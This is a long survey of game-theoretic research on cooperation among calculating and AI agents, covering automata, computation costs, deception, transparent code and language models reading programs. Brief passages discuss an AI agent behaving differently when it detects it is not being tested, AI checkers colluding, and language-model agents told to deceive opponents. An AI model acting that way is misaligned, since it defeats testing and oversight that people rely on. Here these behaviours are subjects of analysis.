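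Volij's proof relies on the fact that every strategy with two or more states has a twin with the same number of states. The twin makes the same moves as the original when the two meet, but it ignores what its partner does. It can therefore spread undetected, and defectors then exploit it. Volij also modelled agents with a capped number of states that repeatedly look at a sample of the others and switch to a best response. With probability one, they all end up defecting. Because these agents calculate their responses, the result supports the view that calculation erodes cooperation, but only for agents that give up memory whenever doing so leaves their payoff unchanged.

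In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, Schlag (1993) reduced an agent's payoff for each state in its automaton, instead of using a tie-breaking rule, and modeled the population with replicator dynamics. Constant defection was again the only single strategy that resisted every small invasion. But tat-for-tit passed a weaker test, which assumes that there are always a few agents who can exploit its unresponsive twins. Those agents keep the twins rare, much as a few defectors stop unconditional lenders from spreading among tit-for-tat players.

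Schlag also found that constant defection becomes easier to invade as players grow more patient (higher δ) and the charge per state (k) shrinks. At k = 0.02, agents that permanently stop lending after their partner's first refusal displace defectors once they make up more than 3.8% of the population if δ = 0.9, or 0.34% if δ = 0.99. Reducing k to 0.005 barely changes these thresholds, so most of the improvement comes from longer relationships.

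### What happens in simulations

Matthijs van Veelen and Julián García simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma in finite populations where each strategy's complexity lowered its payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that larger penalties for complexity led to less cooperation in these simulations.

One reason may be that complexity costs make it harder to escape from defection. Suppose everyone defects, and a newcomer refuses to lend on the first night, then copies what its partner did the night before. Among defectors it never lends, so it earns only k less than they do, the charge for its second state. If k is tiny, such copiers can become common by chance. At δ = 0.9, an agent that always lends then earns 26 from each relationship with a copier, before any charge for states, while a defector earns nothing. A higher k makes copiers less likely to become common.

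In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, simulated agents played games with a fixed number of rounds. A genetic algorithm, which copies and recombines successful strategies, turned a population that often defected into one that cooperated. When larger machines incurred a penalty, cooperation broke down instead. The penalty might have protected cooperation by discouraging agents from counting rounds, but the loss of conditional strategies apparently mattered more. A penalty for switching states frequently did no harm, perhaps because two tit-for-tat players that cooperate never switch.

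### Counting takes seven bits

A limit on memory can also protect cooperation in games of known length. If neither lending agent can have more than 99 states, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium for all 100 nights, because the only strategy that earns more against tit-for-tat needs 100 states. A theorem that Abraham Neyman published in 1985 allows much higher limits. He explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that players can get close to full cooperation even if their machines have many more states than the game has rounds. The limit can be any fixed power of the number of rounds, such as its square or cube, provided the game is long enough.

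Finite automata can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game even when they have enough states to count to the last round. The players begin with a long, randomly chosen pattern of moves that each automaton must store and later reproduce, which leaves too few states for counting. Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a later version of this result that requires a limit on the number of states for only one of the two players. The result no longer protects cooperation once both automata can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

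Exponential growth in the number of states demands little of software, because a program with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. Seven bits are enough to count 100 nights, and 13 bytes can record every move a partner makes in that time. The limit on states in Neyman's theorem is therefore unlikely to sustain cooperation between AI agents with contracts of ordinary length. A charge of k per state also greatly overstates the resources they need to count.

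But even a small charge can outweigh a gain that is far enough in the future. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a theory of games with costly computation, in which each player chooses a program and payoffs can depend on how much time or memory the programs use. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length in which players discount future payoffs. If the lending agents value each night's payoff 5% less than the previous night's, saving 1 on night 100 is worth 0.0062 on night 1. An agent that is charged 0.001 for each of the seven bits would do better not to count. Counting is unprofitable at any charge if the contract is long enough.

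Halpern and Pass also considered a case in which only one player is charged for memory. Suppose that payoffs are not discounted, and that one lending agent has free memory while the other is charged k = 0.03 per state. The first agent lends for 99 nights and then refuses, which gives it a total of 301. Its tit-for-tat partner gets 296 before the memory charge. The partner could raise this to 298 by refusing from night 99, but the 97 extra states would reduce its payoff by 2.91. The two agents therefore lose only one night of mutual lending. They would lose more only if the second agent's memory charge were also low enough to make counting the nights worthwhile.

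### Finding a best response

Rubinstein's model leaves out the effort of working out which machine to use. That effort depends mostly on what the agent knows about its partner.

If the agent knows its partner's machine exactly, finding a best response is easy. Volij presents Rubinstein and Abreu's proof that some best response needs no more states than the partner has. In each of the partner's states, the agent's move determines the next state, so the agent can look for the most profitable path through them. This is a Markov decision problem, for which efficient methods exist. Against a partner with 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ plans that assign one move to each state, but the agent can improve its moves state by state without trying every plan.

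Finding a best response can become much harder if the partner might be any of many machines. In 1990, Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that when the number of possible machines has no fixed limit, no efficient method can find a best response in every case, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can also be solved efficiently. If the number of machines is fixed, a best response can be found efficiently.

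Suppose, for example, that every possible partner refuses to lend for 20 nights and then either lends forever or never lends, depending on what the agent did. One partner lends if the agent lent on night 3, refused on night 7 or lent on night 12. Hundreds of other possible partners each have a different list of three conditions. Since they all act the same way for the first 20 nights, the agent can't tell which partner it has, so it has to choose among about a million patterns of moves to satisfy as many of them as it can. Each extra night doubles the number of patterns. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard problem in computer science.

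The conditions in ordinary norms aren't hidden like this. An agent that may face tit-for-tat, an unconditional lender or a defector has only three machines to consider. The hardness result matters more if developers deliberately obscure the conditions under which their agents cooperate, which would also make it harder for partners to learn that cooperation benefits them.

An advantage in memory can also matter little. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one machine's size is a fixed power of its opponent's, its long-run advantage disappears as both grow. According to Neyman, an exponentially larger machine can gain an advantage by learning to predict its opponent. In the lending game, even that machine couldn't force its partner's payoff below zero, since the partner can always refuse to lend, but it could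 still try to get a larger share of the gains from cooperation.

#### The myth of the folk theorem

In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008), Christian Borgs and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium in repeated games with three or more players is about as hard as in one-shot games, for which no efficient general method is known. The folk theorem makes the problem look easy because the threat of punishment can sustain many patterns of play. But even working out the harshest punishment that several players can jointly impose on another may be intractable.

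Halpern, Pass and Lior Seeman replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2014) that if the players themselves have limited computing power and encryption is secure, an efficient method can find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players. Players who are punishing another player can use encryption to coordinate their random moves in secret, so that player can't predict them. Here, limits on computation make cooperation easier to arrange, because a player with unlimited computing power could break the encryption.

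The dispute has little bearing on the social dilemmas discussed here. In a public goods game, the harshest punishment is to stop contributing, which players can work out without a computer. Finding a punishment is more likely to be difficult in games where punishers have to keep their target from predicting their moves.

### Charging for reasoning on networks

The agents so far could not communicate before playing. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) let agents send a non-binding signal that they intend to cooperate before a one-shot donation game. Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate, while silent defectors do neither. Conditional cooperators signal but cooperate only with partners that also signal. Deceivers signal and then defect. Conditional cooperators and deceivers each lose a reasoning cost γ, measured as a fraction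 of what each player gains from mutual cooperation.

Signalling doesn't sustain cooperation under strong selection if any agent can meet any other. Song and colleagues then placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each plays its four neighbours and tends to copy those that earn more. With b = 6 and c = 1, deceivers dominate when the cost of reasoning, γ, is zero. As γ rises to about 0.14, conditional cooperators and silent defectors coexist with deceivers. Between about 0.16 and 0.26, deceivers die out and both kinds of cooperator survive alongside silent defectors. Above that range, silent defectors take over.

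Cooperation peaks at an intermediate reasoning cost, γ, because raising the cost eliminates deceivers before it eliminates conditional cooperators. The conditional cooperators displace silent defectors, then lose ground to unconditional cooperators, which avoid the cost of reasoning. Silent defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators.

The single peak depends partly on which strategies the model allows. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) added the four remaining ways to combine a signal with responses to the partner's signal. On the grid, cooperation then survived in harder dilemmas, with benefits as low as about 4.3 times the cost. The lending agents, with a ratio of 4, would fall just outside this range. With b = 6 and c = 1, cooperation was fairly high at γ = 0.02, low at around 0.1, where deceivers thrived, and high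 again at 0.18. It collapsed above 0.25. If reasoning is nearly free, a small increase in its cost could therefore reduce cooperation before a larger increase restored it.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the same eight strategies but let agents adopt random ones more often. Unconditional cooperators did best at a moderate reasoning cost across three kinds of network. The researchers suggest that designers could impose a small computational tax on complex logic to make exploitation unprofitable, and they call for further work to test the idea.

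The tax may not work as intended, because all three models apply it equally to deceivers and conditional cooperators. A program that always signals and always defects is as simple as one that always signals and always cooperates. A tax on actual computation would therefore fall on the agents that check their partners' signals and barely affect deceivers.

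## How many calculating agents it takes to change a population

Most populations of AI agents will probably mix calculating agents with agents that follow norms. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue that a minority's influence depends on the incentives it creates for everyone else. A few selfish people can end cooperation if their behaviour gives others a reason to imitate them, but a few cooperative people can also sustain it by giving selfish people a reason to cooperate.

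Economists call two agents' actions strategic complements if one agent gains by doing more when the other does more, and strategic substitutes if it gains by doing less. In the externality game, investments are complements when κ is positive and substitutes when it is negative. In the usual public goods game, contributions are neither, because each one returns the same amount whatever the others give. But agents that match each other's contributions act as if contributions were complements, so one agent's choice can spread through the group.

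### One free-rider among three matchers

In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) used a public goods game in which four players each have 20 tokens and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each player. A player therefore loses 0.6 on each token contributed and gains 12 by withholding all 20. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32.

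Suppose three agents give 20 in the first round and then match the group's average from the round before, while the fourth gives nothing. The average is always three quarters of what the matchers gave, so their contributions shrink by a quarter each round: 20, 15, 11.25, 8.44, 6.33 and 4.75. The free-rider earns 44 in the first round, but from the fourth round on it earns less than the 32 it would have earned if all four had cooperated fully.

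A calculating agent that knows how the matchers behave might therefore do better by contributing. Each extra token it contributes loses it 0.6 now but raises the matchers' later contributions, which return 0.3 in the next round, 0.225 in the round after, and so on. With continuation probability δ, the expected total return is 0.3δ/(1 − 0.75δ). If δ is above 0.8, this total exceeds 0.6 and the agent gives all 20 tokens in every round.

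This no longer works if the group contains a second calculating agent, because fewer matchers respond to the extra token.

| Calculating agents in the group | Most that an extra token can earn back later | Matchers' contribution in round 6 if calculating agents give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When a group has two or three calculating agents, a calculating agent never gains by contributing in order to influence the matchers, however long the group stays together. The calculating agents would contribute only if they also rewarded each other for doing so.

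### One punisher

Suppose a punishing agent replaces one of the matchers after round 6. It gives 20 every round and deducts one token from a member for each token that member gives below the previous round's average. A calculating agent that gives one token less than that average gains 0.6 but loses 1 to the punisher, so it gives at least the average even if it expects no further rounds. The group's average, which had fallen to 3.6, rises to 7.7, 10.8, 13.1, 14.8 and 16.1 over the next five rounds.

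The threat works equally well if all three of the other agents calculate, since each compares 0.6 with 1 whatever the others do. The punisher must be able to punish all three, but never has to if they believe the threat. It must also be committed to punishing, because a calculating agent would not punish anyone in the last round if doing so used up some of its own tokens. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, committed responders secure fair offers for everyone as long as they make up at least a third of responders.

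In experiments without punishment, as Atella-Suri and Kube note, people's contributions often decline until free-riding prevails, and many of the best-known remedies involve punishment.

### When calculating agents follow the crowd

*Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) describes experiments in which groups of four players set prices and then had to adjust to a cut in the money supply. In theory, if all four expect last period's prices to continue, the group needs 12 periods to reach the new equilibrium. If one player predicts the others' prices correctly, the group needs 11 periods when prices are complements, but only two when they are substitutes.

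With complements, the best response to players who keep their prices high is to set a fairly high price, so the calculating player also delays the adjustment. With substitutes, the best response is to cut the price below the new equilibrium, which lowers the average immediately. Mistakes also reduce payoffs more with substitutes, so people have more reason to think carefully. About 70% of participants went straight to the new equilibrium price when prices were substitutes.

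Beliefs about other people can be enough to keep a group from doing better. In a version of the experiment with complements, people adjusted quickly when they knew their three partners were computers that would give best responses. All-human groups took much longer and lost roughly half their income while prices were out of equilibrium. In another version, with a good and a bad equilibrium, several players tried to lead their groups to the good one by setting low prices, but gave up after a few periods of losses.

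The price games suggest that when actions are complements, a few calculating agents will tend to follow an established pattern, including a bad one. The games were not social dilemmas, so they don't show whether calculating agents would cooperate.

Atella-Suri and Kube tested whether people cooperate less when they merely suspect that others are using AI. None of the participants in the main comparison could use AI. Those who knew that some group members might be using it contributed 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 contributed by those who knew that nobody could (p = 0.042). The share who matched others' contributions was similar in both groups, at 80% and 73%.

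There is only weak evidence for the obvious explanation, that people expected AI users to free-ride. Participants' predictions of what others would give barely differed, at 7.28 and 7.79 tokens, but their estimate of the contribution others would consider appropriate fell clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61. The suspicion may have weakened the norm. The experiment needs repeating because it had only about 80 people in each group.

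### How many steps ahead to reason

Calculating agents can also differ in how deeply they reason about each other. Level-k models sort players into types by this depth. Type 0 chooses at random, type 1 plays the best response to type 0, type 2 plays the best response to type 1, and so on.

*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) illustrates such reasoning with the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 200. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim receives their own claim plus 2, and the other receives the lower claim minus 2.

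Type 1 claims 196, which is a best response to random claims. Each later type undercuts the previous one by 1, so type 2 claims 195, type 3 claims 194, and type 195 claims 2, the only Nash equilibrium. Two type 1 players receive 196 each, while two type 195 players receive 2 each. Mohlin reports that most people in experiments reason only one or two steps.

Mohlin modelled populations in which types that earn more become more common, to see whether selection favours deeper reasoning. In one version, players cannot see each other's types. In the other, a higher type recognises a lower one, and two players of the same type recognise each other and play the Nash equilibrium. The table shows what types 1 and 2 earn.

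| | Against type 1 | Against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, types hidden | 196 | 193 |
| Type 2, types hidden | 197 | 195 |
| Type 1, types visible | 2 | 193 |
| Type 2, types visible | 197 | 2 |

When types are hidden, type 2 earns more against either opponent and takes over, although everyone then earns 195 instead of 196. When types are visible, each type does better when it is rare, and the population settles at about half of each. Mohlin finds that the simpler types also survive under two other assumptions about how agents of the same type play each other.

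But both types then earn only about 98 on average, because players of the same type drive each other's claims down to 2. Simpler agents can therefore survive without preserving cooperation.

### When simpler agents survive

A simple agent can survive if its fixed rule is the one a calculating agent would choose. *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) models players who always use the same strategy alongside players who reason to various depths. If repeated reasoning leaves only one sensible strategy, the simple players who already use it do as well as the smartest ones. If maintaining intelligence also lowers payoffs, and more so at higher levels, there is a limit to how smart the survivors can be.

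In a donation game played once, defection is the only strategy that survives such reasoning, so simple defectors would persist beside the calculating agents and simple cooperators would die out. Stahl's model uses a single fixed game, so it leaves out the disadvantage of storing a rule for each of many games.

*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) shows that simple agents can survive even with a strategy that is never a best response. Its example adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors. Some players always choose the fourth move, while optimizers play the best response to what the population did in the previous period. The optimizers all change moves together, so when two of them meet, they tie and earn 1 each. When a fourth-move player meets an optimizer, the fourth-move player earns 1.1 and the optimizer earns 0.1. Two fourth-move players earn nothing against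 each other. If optimizers make up a share y of the population, they average 0.1 + 0.9y and the others average 1.1y, which are equal at y = 1/2. If either group grows beyond half, selection returns the population to that mix.

The result depends on the optimizers responding to past play. An agent that foresaw their next move would earn 2.35 by beating them and average about 1.23 in the same population, while everyone else would average 0.55. Dekel and Scotchmer's example therefore applies more to agents that respond to old data than to agents that can predict one another.

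Speed can protect simple agents too. *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) models agents that look for food. Automatic agents find it more often but eat it at once, while deliberating agents are slower but get more benefit from the same amount by spreading it out. The two kinds can coexist if food is plentiful and the automatic agents' advantage in finding it is small. If food is scarce and that advantage is large, whichever kind is common enough at the start takes over.

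The mix of automatic and deliberating agents can also cycle. In one version, the spread of deliberating agents makes the population denser, which increases the advantage of acting quickly. Automatic agents then spread, the population thins out, and deliberation becomes worthwhile again. Toupo and colleagues found that these cycles lasted only when the environment responded slowly to changes in the population, and that the mix settled down when it responded quickly. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that deliberation can undermine its own advantage as it spreads.

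These cycles concern competition for resources, not cooperation. They also depend on deliberation being slow. In the version with a constant environment, if calculating takes no extra time, deliberating agents do better whatever the mix of agents in the population, unless food is available in every period.

### Adding agents that reciprocate

Developers and regulators could also try to improve cooperation by adding norm-following agents to a population. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) reports a simulation of 1,024 players in public goods games with groups of five. AI agents replaced some of each player's four neighbours, and the players' strategies evolved over 10,000 generations.

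A contribution of 1 returns r/5 to the contributor, where r is the multiplier, so contributors recover their money only if r is at least 5. Agents that always contributed did not change this threshold. They made free-riders richer but gave no one a reason to stop free-riding. Letting players choose how often their AI neighbours contributed didn't help either, because players evolved to have the agents contribute while withholding their own money.

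Agents that mirrored the player lowered the threshold. If a share ρ of the four neighbours copies the player's choice, contributing brings in 4ρ further contributions and returns r(1 + 4ρ)/5 to the player. The player then gets back at least the amount contributed if r is at least 5/(1 + 4ρ).

| Share of neighbours that mirror the player | Lowest multiplier at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 |
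| 25% | 2.50 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

*Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), Michigan State University's announcement of the study's publication in *npj Complexity*, describes AI agents overriding natural human greed. But the players were simulated, and Hintze and Adami assumed that the agents copy each choice perfectly and in the same round. If an agent could respond only in the next round, its response would be worth less to the player, and the threshold would rise to 5/(1 + 4ρδ), which is 2.5 instead of 1.67 when half the neighbours mirror the player and δ = 0.5.

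The mirroring agents must also follow their rule even when they would gain by breaking it, or the policy gives selfish players no reason to cooperate. At r = 2, an agent that calculated its own best response would gain 0.6 by withholding its contribution.

On a network, adding more reciprocating agents can eventually do harm. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed bots at random among agents that copy successful neighbours. In a donation game where each agent has k neighbours, bots that cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors tip the balance towards cooperation once their share exceeds

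(kc/b − 1)/(k − 1).

With b = 4, c = 1 and eight neighbours, that is one agent in seven. Neutral bots, which neither help nor harm anyone, can also tip the balance toward cooperation by reducing contact between cooperators and defectors, but their share must exceed 57%. By the same analysis, bots that cooperated with everyone could not do this at any share, because a defector would earn 4 from each of them and a cooperator only 3, which cancels the benefit of reduced contact. Unconditional help also failed to change incentives in Hintze and Adami's simulations.

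In simulations with 800 agents and four neighbours each, cooperation peaked when bots made up about 40–50% of the network. Above that share, bots separated cooperators from one another and made it harder for cooperation to spread. The formula assumes that payoffs only slightly affect whom agents copy, so the exact shares may not apply in markets with stronger competition.

Bots may increase cooperation more by changing who interacts with whom than by how they play the game themselves. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* reports an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%, and did better than bots that played tit-for-tat. Even a single bot could increase cooperation if its strategy was designed to help cooperators form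 clusters.

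## Whether agents can recognise each other's dispositions

Bots that cooperate only with cooperators have to tell them apart from defectors. Likewise, proposers can make better offers to responders committed to fairness only if they can recognise those responders.

### How accurate recognition has to be

Suppose agents meet at random, play the donation game once and never meet again. Some are conditional cooperators, which try to identify their partner's type and cooperate only if they judge the partner to be another conditional cooperator. The rest always defect. Each judgement is correct with probability r for either type, is independent of the partner's judgement, and uses no resources.

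When two conditional cooperators meet, each helps the other with probability r, so each averages r(b − c). When one meets a defector, it helps by mistake with probability 1 − r. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, they earn more than defectors when

xr(b − c) − (1 − x)(1 − r)c > x(1 − r)b,

which simplifies to x(2r − 1)(b − c) > (1 − r)c. Even if almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, this requires r > b/(2b − c). With b = 4 and c = 1, the minimum is 4/7, or about 57%, only a little better than guessing.

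| Accuracy of readings, r | Share of conditional cooperators needed | Average payoff if all are conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 1.80 |
| 70% | 25% | 2.10 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.40 |
| 90% | 4% | 2.70 |
| 100% | Any | 3.00 |

The assumption most likely to fail is that defectors don't disguise themselves. Suppose a mimic passes for a conditional cooperator as often as a real one does, but always defects. Among conditional cooperators it earns rb, while they earn r(b − c). The mimic's advantage, rc, rises with r, so faking the outward signs of cooperation becomes more profitable as agents get better at reading them. Mimics spread among conditional cooperators unless the disguise lowers a mimic's payoff by more than rc.

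### Hidden preferences, handshakes and deception

Some models of evolved altruism, such as Salahshour and Couzin's, assume that agents know each other's preferences perfectly. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) reviews economic research on what selection favours when agents know less. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and Ely and Yilankaya (2001) considered preferences that nobody can observe. In that case, an agent whose preferences lead it away from its best response loses payoff without changing how its partners treat it. Only Nash equilibria of the underlying game can be stable, which in a one-shot donation game means mutual defection.

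The result reverses when agents can see each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, can then be stable. Arthur Robson described the reason in 1990 as a secret handshake. Suppose a few newcomers enter a population of defectors and recognise each other by a signal that the defectors miss. They defect against everyone else and cooperate among themselves, so they lose nothing to the defectors and earn 3 from each other. They spread however rare they are at first, as in the last row of the table. A handshake can fail if the existing agents already use every available signal, or if they respond to the new one in a way that harms the newcomers.

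A reliable signal can matter even if agents seldom receive it. Suppose both agents see each other's type with certainty in 1% of encounters, and conditional cooperators defect in the other 99%. Conditional cooperators average only 0.03 from meeting each other, but defectors earn less, so conditional cooperators can spread from any starting share. Signals that are 60% accurate in every encounter help only if two-thirds of agents are already conditional cooperators. Pardo (2017) proves in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that almost uninformative signals leave every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates alone earns less) stable, however often agents receive them. Inspecting AI agents thoroughly but occasionally might therefore support cooperation better than superficial checks in every encounter.

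Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each agent in their model has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce its payoff. When a more sophisticated agent meets a less sophisticated one, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about the move it intends to make. Agents of the same level see each other's preferences.

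Even with deception this powerful, only efficient populations can be stable, because the most sophisticated agents can use a secret handshake among themselves. But in most games, stability also requires the efficient action to be a best response to itself. If two agents choose between data formats and both do best by using the newer one, a population of the least sophisticated agents can be stable, since nobody gains by deceiving them. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is efficient but defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating, no population is stable.

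The result also depends on whether agents of the same level can observe each other's preferences. If they can't, any strict equilibrium in which everyone takes the same action can be stable, even an inefficient one.

In Heller and Mohlin's 2019 version, deception succeeds only in some encounters. Under mild extra assumptions, an efficient outcome is then stable if the effective cost of deception exceeds what an agent gains by deviating alone. This supports the view that easier calculation weakens cooperation, provided that it also makes deception easier. Better calculation could instead help agents detect deception, but the model can't separate the two effects because it assumes that agents who deceive well also detect deception well.

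### Cooperating without looking

An agent can lose a partner's trust just by being seen to calculate. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) model this with the envelope game in *Cooperate without looking*.

Suppose one firm's agent runs backups for a client. Each night it does so, both firms gain 3. If it sells the machine time to someone else instead, the client loses 15 and the agent's firm earns 4 on an ordinary night or 20 on a busy one. One night in five is busy. Each night has four steps:

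1. Chance determines whether the night is ordinary or busy, and an envelope hides the result.
2. The agent decides whether to look inside.
3. It runs the backup or sells the time.
4. The client, having seen both decisions, ends the relationship or continues it. If it continues, there is another night with probability δ = 0.75.

Suppose first that the client leaves only after a missed backup. If the agent looks, it learns when a night is busy. Selling the time on a busy night earns 20, while running backups for as long as the relationship lasts earns an expected 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. The agent therefore runs backups on ordinary nights and sells the time on the first busy one. It earns 16 on average over the relationship, but the client loses 1.5, so the client would do better not to deal with it.

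Now suppose the client leaves as soon as the agent looks. An agent that looks then has no future business with the client to lose, so it sells the time regardless of what it finds, earning an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2. An agent that never looks and always runs the backup earns 12, and so does its client. A calculating agent that works this out beforehand will choose not to look.

In general, let a be the agent's payoff for cooperating in one round, L and H the payoffs for defecting when the temptation is low or high, and h the chance that it is high. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

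a/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − h)L + hH,

while cooperating after looking requires a/(1 − δ) ≥ H. An agent that looks must resist the largest temptation, whereas one that doesn't look has to resist only the average. In the backup example, the first condition holds when δ is at least 0.58 and the second when it is at least 0.85. Between those values, the agent cooperates only if it doesn't look.

Neither condition includes the effort of looking, so making calculation easier doesn't change the result. The result depends on whether the partner can see the agent look. Jagau and van Veelen also raised the possibility that partners can see deliberation. Hoffman and colleagues ran replicator dynamics from many random starting populations. Some settled on cooperation without looking, some on a mixture of cooperators that looked and cooperators that didn't, and others on permanent defection. Cooperation without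 looking lasted only if enough partners left agents that looked. Partners have a reason to leave such agents as long as there is some chance that an agent will look.

*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to a game where not looking makes someone more attractive as a partner. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged people who returned a lost wallet without hesitation more favourably than those who hesitated. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports that people cooperate in this way to show that others can trust them.

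People often reveal that they are calculating by taking longer to answer, and sometimes by blushing or stammering. Software can calculate without these signs, in milliseconds or on a machine that its partner never sees. A developer who wanted an agent to benefit from not looking at the temptation to defect would have to show that the agent had no access to information about it.

### Programs that read each other's code

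Software agents may be able to reveal their dispositions by showing their code, a possibility Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would earn more by submitting a different one.

The lending agents' owners could each submit this program for a single night of lending:

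```
def choose(my_code, partner_code):
    if partner_code == my_code:
        return "lend"
    return "refuse"
```

Two copies lend to each other, and each owner earns 3. If one owner submits any other program, the other owner's program refuses to lend to it, and the first owner earns at most zero. Submitting the same program is therefore a best response, even for an owner who cares only about its own payoff and will never meet the other again. In the ordinary one-shot game, an agent can change its move without affecting its partner's, but here a program that refuses to lend has different code, so the partner's program refuses as well. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by lending to a program that always refuses.

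Matching source code is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable stops two programs from cooperating, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Researchers have therefore designed programs that search for a proof of what the other program will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study several in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, including DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if one shows that its partner will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit DupocBot.

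Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they search long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If there is a short enough proof that the copies cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

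Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects. A program that cooperates by default can therefore lose to one that defects by default, even when each can read the other's code.

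In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with eight programs, every randomly chosen starting population evolved to full cooperation when the programs could identify each other exactly. With ten programs, 97.5% did. The researchers then gave the programs only partial information. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a partner they would cooperate with, full cooperation required information that removed 48% of the uncertainty about that partner's identity. At 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete information to reach full cooperation. The exact thresholds depend on the chosen programs, but the results suggest that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation abruptly. That would be welcome in some settings, because Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to model collusion between AI systems that are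 supposed to check each other.

#### When the code reveals too little

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if agents can change their moves without changing what their partners observe, transparency adds no pure-equilibrium outcomes to those of the original game, much as when preferences are hidden. This applies to an agent that partners know only from tests, because it can behave differently whenever it can tell that it isn't being tested. It also applies to published code if partners can't verify that it is the code that will run.

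Most AI agents also have no short program to publish. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and that different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's parameters into another would require enormous computation and give the second network no clear description of the first. Ordinary code is easier to read, but no algorithm can determine how every program will behave. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in an open tournament in 2013 where programs received each other's code, the top three entries ignored the code and played randomly.

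### Language models as readers

Language models can read both code and descriptions in ordinary language, without having to prove anything about the code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested how well models could predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

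These figures are far above the 57% needed in the donation game, but they come from a different task. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both count as cooperative in this test, though only tit-for-tat would retaliate against a defector. The programs also came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to mislead a reader.

In the second part of the study, agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other, and could read their opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, replicator dynamics led to stable populations of either non-deceptive or deceptive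 agents, depending on the starting mixture. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

The study offers little evidence about program equilibrium. Each program played ten rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could sustain cooperation, and the programs made much less use of their opponents' code after the first game. Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program as a best response to the other player's code. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players have little reason to betray each other.

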